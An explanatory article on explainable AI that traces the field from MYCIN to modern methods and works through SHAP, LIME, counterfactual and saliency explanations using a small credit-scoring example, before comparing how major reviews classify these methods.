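# Explainable AI: how its methods are classified and why research on it has grown

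## What explainable AI is and where the two drivers come from

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on making the workings or outputs of AI models understandable to a given audience. Some researchers build models that people can understand directly, while others develop methods for explaining models that nobody can understand unaided. The problem dates back to medical programs of the 1970s, the name comes from a US Army training game of 2004, and the number of papers began to surge around 2017. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used review by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), identifies understanding models and complying with regulation as the two prevailing goals among people who want explanations. Both goals are possible causes, or drivers, of the field's growth.

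### A refused loan

A bank that uses machine learning to decide on loans starts with records of past customers' incomes and debts, and of whether they repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model's outputs fit those records. The trained model then turns a new customer's application into an estimated risk of default, and the bank refuses the loan if the risk is too high.

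A transparent model is one that its audience can understand directly. If a loan model adds up a handful of weighted items, for example, a loan officer can redo the sum by hand and see which items made the difference. A model is a black box if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It may be a neural network that combines the applicant's details through millions of parameters, or a simple formula that its vendor keeps secret.

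An explanation tells someone how or why a model produced an output, and its usefulness depends heavily on who that person is. IBM researchers designed a software toolkit around this point. In the loan scenario of *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a loan officer wants to check the model's approval of an applicant, Alice, and a suitable method finds similar people whose applications also succeeded. Another applicant, Bob, wants an explanation based on his own profile. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a later account of the same toolkit, adds a data scientist, who may need to understand the model's behaviour as a whole before the bank uses it.

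An explanation that serves one of these people can be useless to another. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of a bank that tells person A that it denied the loan because A's credit score was similar to person B's. An engineer might learn something from that, but the applicant learns almost nothing and still doesn't know what to change. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a similar complaint, also using credit scoring as its example. It cites empirical results that people without machine-learning experience find the output of current explanation methods alien, and concludes that the methods are aimed at developers.

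### Interpretability and explainability

The field's two central terms, "interpretability" and "explainability", have no settled meanings. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that authors use them interchangeably, and they propose a distinction. They describe interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is an active property and covers any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. They define explainable AI as AI that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make the way it works "clear or easy to understand". But their glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain or provide meaning in understandable terms, which sounds much like the active property.

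Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish explainability from interpretability differently. For them, explainability aims to give people access to a system's reasoning context, its model, or the evidence for its decision, in a form they can understand. Interpretability further requires that someone can explain the model's decisions, individually or as a whole, so that people understand how the model works, and that people also understand what the model is for.

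The difference matters for the refused loan, for example if the decision came from a neural network with a separate explanation method attached. The combination is explainable under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' first definition, but the network is not interpretable, because interpretability has to come from the model's own design. The network could count as interpretable under Schwalbe and Finzel's definition if the explanations are good enough and the staff know the model's purpose. Their term "interpretable models" is narrower and covers only models that normally need no extra method. Counts of "interpretable" systems in two papers may therefore cover different things.

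From here on, "transparent model" means a model that its audience can understand without a separate explanation method, and "post-hoc explanation" means an explanation that a separate method produces after training. Explainable AI covers both. The word "interpretability" will appear only where an author uses it and in the name "mechanistic interpretability", which is research that tries to identify the internal components and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour.

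### From expert systems to deep learning

Researchers studied explanation long before neural networks dominated AI. In the 1970s they studied it mainly in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases, identified likely organisms and recommended treatments. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the first explanation feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in LISP, the system's programming language. The team then noticed that an English version would help physicians too, and the first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, included it.

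Two further commands, WHY and HOW, let users trace the program's reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how this worked. The developers wrote every rule using a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for translating it into English. During a consultation, the program also recorded a tree of its goals, the rules it tried for each goal, and why rules failed. WHY moved up this tree towards the final goal, and HOW moved down it towards the evidence.

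In one printed session, MYCIN prompts the user to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The reply lists the facts already established about the organism, then the rule the program is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. Typing WHY again displays the next goal, which is to determine the organism's exact identity. Typing HOW about any established fact displays either the rule behind it or the answer the user typed earlier.

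Such explanations had the advantage of showing the actual rule the program applied. But MYCIN did not encode why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, so it could repeat a medical rule but not justify it. The developers found this especially damaging in teaching, because students did not already know the rules. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a successor called NEOMYCIN partly addressed this by encoding problem-solving strategies explicitly and using them in its explanations.

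Looking back, the MYCIN team listed five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Under persuasion, they observed that physicians are morally and legally responsible for their actions, and so must understand a program's recommendation before acting on it. Something like both later drivers already appears here, although the legal duty fell on the doctor and no law yet required anything of the software. The team's survey of 200 physicians also found that good explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review by Mueller and colleagues, reports researchers' finding that physicians would ignore an expert system's advice if it came without a rationale.

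Strong demand for explanations did not keep the research going. Darlington (2008) found that work on explanation in healthcare expert systems had largely lapsed after MYCIN, and that few systems offered acceptable explanations. Expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s, which Schwalbe and Finzel attribute to the difficulty of capturing specialists' often unspoken knowledge. Users had wanted explanations for decades without producing a boom in papers, which is a reason to be wary of simple accounts of the later growth.

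The name "Explainable AI (XAI)" came from work on Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army officers to lead an infantry company. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used it for a feature that let players click on a simulated soldier after a mission and choose questions about what the platoon had been doing. The designers credited MYCIN as a forerunner. They worried that trainees who could not connect their orders with the soldiers' behaviour would blame the software for their own mistakes.

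*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Core, Lane, van Lent and colleagues (2006), credited the 2004 paper with coining the term and pointed out a difficulty that goes beyond games. If a programmer writes a fixed procedure in which a soldier always throws a grenade before the team enters a room, an explanation system can report that the grenade came first, but it cannot explain why, because the procedure doesn't record the purpose.

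A deep neural network (one with many layers) is an extreme case of this difficulty. It has no hand-written rules to read, and learning algorithms set its parameters, which carry no labels. Researchers began working on the problem early; Schwalbe and Finzel mention methods from 1992 for visualising the numerical data of neural networks. The problem became pressing once deep networks outperformed older techniques and came into use in medicine, finance and other fields where decisions affect people's lives. Schwalbe and Finzel also link the renewed attention to a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018.

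### Surveys, systematic reviews and surveys of surveys

Much of the evidence about the field comes from literature reviews, which differ in what they can establish. An ordinary survey organises papers that its authors think important and need not say how they were found, so it is useful for ideas but a weak basis for counting. A systematic review states its search terms, sources and selection rules so that others can repeat it, and it can support counts within the databases it searched. A survey of surveys, which takes earlier reviews as its material, is good evidence of how reviewers divide up the field, but it may include the same underlying papers many times.

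The labels overlap. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call their account of roughly 400 contributions an "overview" and, in its conclusion, a "systematic review". Schwalbe and Finzel used a systematic search to write a survey of surveys. They ran combinations of terms through Google Scholar, scanned the first 300 results of each search by title and the promising ones by abstract, and followed references to further reviews. They went through more than 70 surveys and discuss over 50.

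Schwalbe and Finzel write that interest in explainable AI has risen exponentially, citing Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and three other reviews. Because the claim relies on those reviews, it doesn't confirm the growth with a second measurement.

### The figure behind the two drivers

The claim that explainable AI has two drivers comes from Figure 2 of the review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The diagram matches purposes to five audiences for explanations: domain experts who use a model, people affected by its decisions, developers and data scientists, managers and executives, and regulators. Its caption identifies two goals that prevail across these audiences: "need for model understanding, and regulatory compliance". The caption also credits an IBM image as partial inspiration, citing a 2019 slide presentation by Francesca Rossi on AI ethics for businesses, so the diagram derives partly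 from a company's picture of its stakeholders.

Alongside it, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list nine goals that they found in the literature, with the main audience for each. Regrouped by audience, the list looks like this:

| Audience | Goals |
|---|---|
| Domain experts | Trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, interactivity |
| Affected users | Trustworthiness, informativeness, fairness, accessibility, interactivity, privacy awareness |
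| Developers, data scientists and product owners | Transferability, informativeness, confidence, accessibility |
| Managers and executives | Causality, informativeness, confidence, accessibility |
| Regulators | Causality, informativeness, confidence, fairness, privacy awareness |

Informativeness means giving people enough information about a model's inner relations to support their own decisions. Transferability concerns knowing a model's limits well enough to reuse it elsewhere, confidence concerns its stability, and accessibility means letting non-specialists help improve the model.

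Regulatory compliance is not one of the nine goals. The list cites more than 100 references for informativeness, 14 for fairness and one for privacy awareness. Fairness and privacy awareness are the goals closest to a regulator's concerns, so by this count the literature supports the first half of the caption far better than the second. However, the count records only the aims that authors state in their papers, and a researcher whose grant exists because of a law may still write only about understanding the model.

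In the review's text, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues refer to the same diagram when they discuss two causes of the trouble with unexplained models. One is a gap between researchers and business, which they see mostly in strictly regulated sectors, such as banking and health, that hesitate to put their assets at risk. The other concerns knowledge, because researchers increasingly pursue performance scores while understanding also matters to science and society. These causes resemble the two goals in the caption but are not the same, since a bank may avoid a black-box model out of caution about money even where no rule forbids it. Both are also causes of a practical problem, so treating them as causes of the growth in research requires a further inference.

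The closest Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come to that step is a remark about their graph of rising publication numbers. They write that the outbreak of papers "shares its rationale with the research agendas of national governments and agencies". They don't test this claim or their claim that the two goals are prevalent. A test could compare the dates of laws and funding programmes with the dates of papers, or compare regulated fields with unregulated ones. The remark also leaves the direction of influence open. Governments may have funded the papers, which would make their agendas a cause of the growth. Or officials and researchers may both have been reacting to the spread of black-box models, in which case agendas and papers would have grown together even if neither influenced the other.

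## The distinctions that most classifications share

Classifications of explainable AI differ in their details, but most share four distinctions. The first is between transparent models and post-hoc explanations. The second is between local explanations, which concern one output, and global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour as a whole. The third is between model-agnostic methods, which need only inputs and outputs, and model-specific methods, which use the internals of one type of model. The fourth is the form of the explanation, such as a set of numbers, a rule or a similar case. A very small model of credit risk can illustrate all four.

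### A credit score with four possible cases

Suppose a lender computes a risk score from two facts about each applicant. D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the applicant has made a late payment and 0 otherwise. The formula is

score = 10 + 20D + 30L + 20DL

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. Only four kinds of applicant exist:

| High debt (D) | Late payment (L) | Score | Decision |
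|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | Refuse |

The applicant who wants an explanation has both problems and scores 80. The last term of the formula, 20DL, is an interaction because it adds 20 points only when both problems are present. High debt therefore adds 20 points for someone who has always paid on time and 40 points for someone who hasn't. This interaction alone makes several reasonable explanations of the refusal differ from one another.

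### Three levels of transparency

The usual way of grading transparent models has three levels. It comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted it with some changes.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as they easily can with the credit formula.

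Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. A formula with 200 readable terms could be decomposable even though nobody could simulate it. The credit formula is also decomposable, but its parts need careful reading, because the 20 in front of D is the effect of debt only for people without a late payment. Lipton warns that the weights of linear models can mislead in a related way. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

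Lipton's version of algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trains the model. Training a linear model provably reaches a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but no such guarantee is available for deep neural networks. If the lender chose the four numbers in the credit formula by least squares, from records that include all four kinds of applicant, exactly one set of numbers fits those records best.

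Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define algorithmic transparency differently, as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output, although their example (the error surface of a linear model) still concerns training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three levels and also defines algorithmic transparency by the path from input to output.

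Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels as nested, so every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be more transparent at one level and less transparent at another. For example, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's accuracy. Its training is well understood, but those inputs are hard to interpret. The deep network's inputs are easier to interpret, but its training is less well understood.

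Size matters as much as the type of model. A small decision tree is simulatable. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it becomes merely decomposable as it grows, and merely algorithmically transparent once it is very large and combines features in complex ways. They list six types of model that can reach all three levels:

- linear and logistic regression
- decision trees
- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the majority outcome of the most similar past cases
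- rule-based models
- generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input
- Bayesian models, which represent probabilistic links between variables.

In their scheme, combinations of many decision trees, support vector machines and multi-layer neural networks reach none of the levels of transparency and always need a post-hoc explanation. Lipton is more sceptical of sorting models by type, arguing that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

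### Post-hoc explanations and their six families

A post-hoc explanation leaves the trained model as it is, so it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. But it may convey something useful about the model without revealing how the model works. Lipton discusses post-hoc methods under four headings: text, visualisation, local explanations and examples. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the same four and add simplification and feature relevance.

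A text explanation describes the model's behaviour in words or symbols, for example in a statement that the applicant was refused because of high debt together with a late payment. A visualisation shows the behaviour as a picture, such as a chart of credit score against debt with one line for people who have paid late and a flatter one for people who haven't. A local explanation covers only part of the model's behaviour, such as its treatment of applicants similar to this one. An explanation by example gives related cases, perhaps a past applicant with the same two problems whom the lender also refused. Simplification replaces the model with a simpler one that imitates it. Feature relevance methods give each input a number for its influence on the output.

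These families overlap because their names refer to different things. "Local" refers to how much of the model an explanation covers, "text" to its form, and "simplification" to how it was made. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME, a popular method described below, under both local explanation and simplification. Schwalbe and Finzel avoid some of this confusion by separating an explanation's content from its presentation. For example, a pair of relevance numbers has the same content in a bar chart as in a sentence. They also treat counterfactuals (statements of what change would have altered the output) as a type of output, while the six families have no separate category for them.

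Text explanations call for particular caution. Lipton describes a system in which one model played a game and a second model turned the first one's internal states into sentences about strategy. The researchers had trained the second model to match human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound plausible without describing what the first model did.

Some models fall between transparent and post-hoc. Schwalbe and Finzel have a category for self-explaining models, which produce an explanation as an extra output. For example, ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing patches of it with prototype patches, so it can explain the label "sparrow" by highlighting a beak that resembles other sparrows' beaks. The explanation is part of the model's design, but the rest of the network remains hard to follow.

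### One decision or the whole model

According to Schwalbe and Finzel, local explanations address why the model made a given decision, and global explanations address how it makes decisions in general. The two can give different figures for the same feature. A partial dependence plot, which is global, shows the model's average output for each value of one feature. If half of the lender's applicants have a late payment, the average score is 25 without high debt and 55 with it, a difference of 30. An individual conditional expectation plot, which is local, shows the model's output for one applicant at each value of the feature. For the person in the example, the score is 40 without high debt and 80 with it, a difference of 40. High debt adds either 20 or 40 points to each applicant's score, so the global figure of 30 is correct as an average but doesn't match any individual applicant.

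Researchers sometimes build global explanations from local ones. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, proposed choosing a small, varied set of individual explanations to represent the whole model. SpRAy clusters the explanations of many individual images to find patterns in a model's behaviour. However, an explanation's accuracy near one case guarantees little about its accuracy elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter for one prediction may not matter overall, and vice versa.

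### Dividing the score with Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. The refused applicant's score is 70 points higher than that of someone with neither problem, and a feature attribution divides those 70 points between debt and the late payment. The interaction between the two makes the points hard to divide, since 20 of them appear only when both problems are present.

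Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1951 as a game theory method for dividing a group's gains among its members. In this case, the features start at a baseline of D = L = 0 and switch to the applicant's values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature switches, taken over every possible order.

If debt comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30 (20 points), and the late payment then raises it from 30 to 80 (50 points). If the late payment comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 40 (30 points), and debt then raises it from 40 to 80 (40 points). Averaging over the two orders gives (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 for debt and (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 for the late payment. These add up to 70, which is the applicant's score minus the baseline score (80 − 10). Each feature's value is the points it adds on its own plus half of the interaction.

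For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over S of [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

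*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the Shapley value central to explainable AI with a framework called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that give each feature a number, called its attribution, and add these numbers up. They required three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the baseline add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. They showed that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

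That result is a strong argument for Shapley values over attributions that lack such a justification. But it applies only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. In the credit example, that decision was implicit in the choice of a baseline with no debt and no late payment.

### Imitating the model near one applicant

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a decision by fitting a simpler model to the black box around one case. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the case by features a person can read, such as words in a text, each either present or absent. They then create many variations by removing some of those features, run each one through the black box, and fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original case.

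In general terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises a loss plus a penalty for complexity. The loss measures how badly g imitates the black box near the case, and the penalty keeps g short enough to read, for example by limiting the number of words it can use. With only two features the credit example needs no penalty, and with only four cases it needs no random sampling. The task reduces to choosing the numbers a, b and c that minimise

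sum over the four cases of w × [score − (a + bD + cL)]²

where w is the weight of each case. The simple model has no interaction term, so it can't match all four scores, and the weights determine where it makes its errors.

With equal weights, the best fit is 5 + 30D + 40L. Its coefficients equal the Shapley values, although its prediction for the applicant is 75 rather than 80. The coefficients match because, with two features, both methods take a plain average of a feature's two possible effects. With three features, each feature has four effects, depending on which of the other two are present. The Shapley value weights these effects 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, whereas an equally weighted regression on all eight cases weights each 1/4, so the results can differ.

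Equal weights also make the fit global, since it is the same for every applicant. LIME instead gives less weight to cases farther from the one being explained. If the refused applicant's own case has weight 1, the two cases that differ in one factor have 0.5, and the case that differs in both has 0.25, the best fit is roughly 1.1 + 33.3D + 43.3L. Its error for the applicant shrinks from 5 points to about 2.2, while its error for someone with neither problem grows from 5 to about 8.9. If the weights are centred on that person instead, the coefficients become 26.7 and 36.7, because the interaction matters less there.

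The weights are also a choice. Ribeiro and colleagues use the function exp(−distance²/σ²), in which σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The weights above correspond to σ² of about 1.44. As σ approaches zero, almost all the weight falls on the applicant's own case, and infinitely many linear models fit a single case perfectly. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME's surrogate may degenerate when σ becomes very small.

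Lundberg and Lee connected the two methods by finding the weights that make this kind of regression return Shapley values. Their weights are infinite for the baseline and the full case, which forces the fit to match both exactly. In the credit example, the fit is 10 + 30D + 40L, which gives the correct scores of 10 for the baseline and 80 for the full case. They criticised LIME's heuristic weights because the resulting attributions can violate local accuracy or consistency.

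LIME can be informative even with heuristic weights. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learnt a quirk of the dataset, which was not apparent from its accuracy score.

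### Changing the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The applicant would have scored 30 without the late payment, or 40 without the high debt. Both scores are below the threshold of 50, so removing either factor alone would have reversed the refusal.

Shapley values do not provide this information. If this applicant paid off the debt, the score would fall by 40 points, from 80 to 40, and the lender would approve the loan. Debt's Shapley value is correctly 30, because it averages debt's effect with and without a late payment, and this applicant has a late payment. Subtracting 30 from 80 gives 50, which wrongly suggests that the lender would still refuse the loan.

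*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed the method partly with the GDPR in mind, describes an ideal counterfactual as one that changes the values as little as possible, but adds that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one. The smallest change is also hard to define. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely share a scale, so someone has to decide, for example, how much of a change in income equals a given change in years of employment. In the credit example, counting the changed factors doesn't show which counterfactual is closer, because both change the same number.

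In the surveys that Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed, researchers want counterfactuals to be similar to the original case, to change few features, to respect known causal relations and to describe a change the person can make. The applicant may be able to reduce the debt but can't undo a late payment. The debt counterfactual is therefore more useful, even though both the Shapley values and the local surrogate assign more points to the late payment.

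### A rule for every applicant

The rule "refuse if the applicant has both high debt and a late payment" reproduces the lender's decision in all four cases. It is a global surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original everywhere. Its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the original model computes, depends on which output matters. It matches every decision but not the scores, since it treats applicants who score 10, 30 and 40 alike. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whom the lender refuses. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates, the rule would not explain why borrowers were charged different rates.

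Researchers have extracted such rules from real models since at least 1995. Schwalbe and Finzel mention TREPAN, a method from that year that approximates a trained model with a decision tree. They also report that rule extraction reached its limits with large neural networks. A set of rules that closely imitates such a network may be too long for anyone to read.

### Access to the model's internals

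Every explanation so far except the formula itself is model-agnostic, because it needs only the four inputs and their outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted this property so that people could compare very different models and explain ones that did not exist yet. The disadvantage is that the method has to run the model many times. Using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction from Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

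The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows much faster with the number of features. Two yes-or-no features give four cases, while 30 give more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore offered both kinds of approximation. Kernel SHAP works with any model, sampling combinations of features and using the regression described above. Other versions save time by using a model's structure. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network.

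SHAP is difficult to classify as either model-agnostic or model-specific. Schwalbe and Finzel list it as model-agnostic, which is true of the general method, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several model-specific approximations among the strategies in the original SHAP paper. The Shapley value is a quantity, so the distinction applies to the algorithm that estimates it.

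Between the two extremes, Schwalbe and Finzel recognise hybrid methods that need some of a model's intermediate results but not its full architecture. For example, DeepRED extracts decision trees from the outputs of successive layers of a network and combines them into rules.

The explanations of the refused loan fall into place as follows:

| Explanation | Transparent or post-hoc | Local or global | Agnostic or specific | Form of output | Post-hoc family |
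|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Transparent | Global, and gives each single score | Specific | Equation | None |
| Shapley values: debt 30, late payment 40 | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic | Feature attribution | Feature relevance |
| LIME-style surrogate: debt 33.3, late payment 43.3 | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic | Linear model, read as feature attribution | Local and simplification |
| Removing either factor leads to approval | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic | Counterfactual | No family of its own |
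| "Refuse if both" | Post-hoc | Global | Agnostic | Rule | Simplification |

The same explanation can sometimes fit more than one category. For example, a loan officer who has the model's formula could work out the counterfactuals by hand, without a post-hoc method.

### Why correct explanations differ

Some of the differences in the table are unsurprising, since a counterfactual and an attribution have different purposes. More troubling is that even Shapley values, with their proof of uniqueness, can take several values for this one refusal. All of these calculations are correct:

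| What the Shapley calculation divides | Debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Score, compared with someone who has neither problem | 30 | 40 |
| Score, compared with the average where each problem affects half of applicants independently | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Score, compared with the average where half of applicants have both problems and half have neither, varying each feature separately | 15 | 20 |
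| Score, in that same population, inferring each missing feature from the known one | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Decision, counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0, compared with someone who has neither problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rows differ only in their standard of comparison. The second row uses the average applicant, who scores 40, which leaves only 40 points to divide.

In the third and fourth rows, the lender's applicants always have both high debt and a late payment, or neither. One way to calculate the shares is to vary each feature separately, which means running the formula on combinations that never occur, such as high debt with no late payment. Another is to infer the missing feature from the known one. Debt and the late payment then get equal shares because they carry the same information, although the formula gives them different weights. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*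 (2025) uses a similar population, with two features that always agree, and argues that explanations that infer missing features can mislead.

If the formula were 10 + 30L and did not include debt, the inferring calculation would still give debt half of the credit in this population. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that some versions assign influence to features that the model never uses. They conclude that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". This does not contradict Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which establishes a unique answer only for a given way of representing missing features. Most of the disagreement is about which way to choose. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with fixed baseline values, as in the table's first row.

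The last row of the table differs for another reason: it explains the decision instead of the score. Neither problem alone leads to refusal, so the attribution is split equally between them. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found such discrepancies in standard statistical models. The most important feature and the sign of an attribution could change depending on whether they explained a probability, its log-odds or the accept-or-reject decision.

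Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, extend the point to every method that divides one prediction among its features. They argue that all such methods depend on choices such as what counts as an absent feature, what to compare against, and which neighbourhood is local. They propose that researchers report these choices along with the numbers. For the refused applicant, "the late payment contributed 40 points" is incomplete without "compared with someone who has neither problem".

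### Who may see the formula

The credit formula is transparent only to someone who can see it. To an applicant who is told only that they were refused, it is as much a black box as a large neural network.

Other people have partial access. An auditor who can submit test applications and see their scores can reconstruct the formula from just four applications. If the lender reveals decisions but not scores, the same four tests show only the rule "refuse if both factors are present". The auditor could then divide responsibility for the refusal equally between the two factors, but could not discover that a late payment weighs more than debt. What an outsider can explain therefore depends partly on which outputs the lender discloses.

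Lenders use transparent models. Lipton reports that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Applicants benefit from this interpretability only if they learn the inputs and weights, which a lender has some reason to withhold. Borrowers can lower their debt ratio, one of FICO's inputs, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises their score without improving their ability to repay.

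Even people who can see how a model works may not be able to use it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that linear and logistic regression can need post-hoc explanations, mainly visualisations, when the audience isn't expert. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% of the time when given natural frequencies (such as 8 people in 100).

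### When the inputs have no readable features

Debt and late payments mean something to a borrower, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. For images, an attribution often takes the form of a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions that matter most to the output. A common version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a given class would change with a tiny change to each pixel.

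If D and L in the credit formula are treated as continuous quantities, the gradient at the refused applicant's values is 40 for debt and 50 for the late payment. These numbers measure sensitivity at one point and do not add up to the 70 points that need explaining. The Integrated Gradients method instead averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. On the straight path from D = L = 0, it gives 30 for debt and 40 for the late payment, the same as the Shapley values in this case.

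Lipton warns that saliency maps can mislead, because changing one pixel may produce a very different map. SmoothGrad, which Schwalbe and Finzel describe, is meant to reduce this instability by averaging gradients over random samples close to the image. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, but model-agnostic methods such as RISE can produce maps without it. RISE randomly dims patches of the image and records how the classifier's confidence changes.

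All of these maps show which parts of an image are relevant, but not what the model responds to in those parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches of the photograph can't reveal the reason for the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

Concept-based explanations use ideas that people have words for, such as a colour, a texture or an object part. In TCAV, a researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that don't. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups using the outputs of one internal layer of the network. The classifier gives a direction in those outputs that corresponds to the concept, and the researcher measures how much the score for a class changes along it. Network Dissection matches individual filters, the pattern-detecting units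 of an image network, to labelled concepts. Each filter is matched to the concept whose location in the images best overlaps with the filter's activity.

Both methods can find only concepts that somebody thought to supply. ACE, another method in Schwalbe and Finzel's survey, avoids this limit by grouping image patches that the network represents similarly and treating each group as a candidate concept. A person still has to inspect the patches and decide what, if anything, they have in common.

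## How the large reviews built their taxonomies

A reviewer arranging several hundred papers into a taxonomy (a system of named categories) must decide which distinction comes first. A saliency map and a counterfactual belong in the same branch if explanations are divided by how much of the model they cover, because both concern a single output, but in different branches if explanations are divided by form. The search method also shapes the taxonomy, which rarely has a category for work that the search missed. The large reviews of 2018 to 2024 differ in both choices, partly because they were written for different readers.

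### Starting from the problem to be solved

Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) introduces researchers and practitioners to a young and fast-growing field. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, it discusses 381 papers and covers methods, metrics, cognitive questions and systems in which people and machines work together. That breadth left little room for individual methods, and Schwalbe and Finzel rated the review 1 out of 5 for how fully it discusses each one.

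*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) is meant to let researchers look up methods that suit their problem, their type of black box and the explanation they need. It first separates explaining an existing black box, which it calls reverse engineering, from designing a transparent model from the start. It then divides reverse engineering into three problems, making four in all. In the table below, b is the black box, D is a set of data and x is a single case. The last column counts the entries in the survey's main table of methods.

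| Problem | Starting material | Result | Methods listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | b and D | An understandable model that mimics b as a whole | 22 |
| Outcome explanation | b, D and x | An explanation of b's output for x | 7 |
| Inspection | b and D | A picture or text that shows how b behaves | 13 |
| Transparent box design | D | An understandable model, with no black box involved | 12 |

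In the refused loan example, the rule "refuse if both" solves the model explanation problem, and the LIME-style surrogate solves the outcome explanation problem. A partial dependence plot belongs in the inspection category. The lender's formula would count as transparent box design if the lender had set out to find a readable model.

Under each problem, Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the form of the explanation, which they call the explanator. They list eight forms: decision trees, rules, feature importance, saliency masks, sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots, prototypes and neuron activity. At further levels, they sort methods by the type of black box and the type of input data. The survey follows the same order, with a section for each problem and subsections for the explanators.

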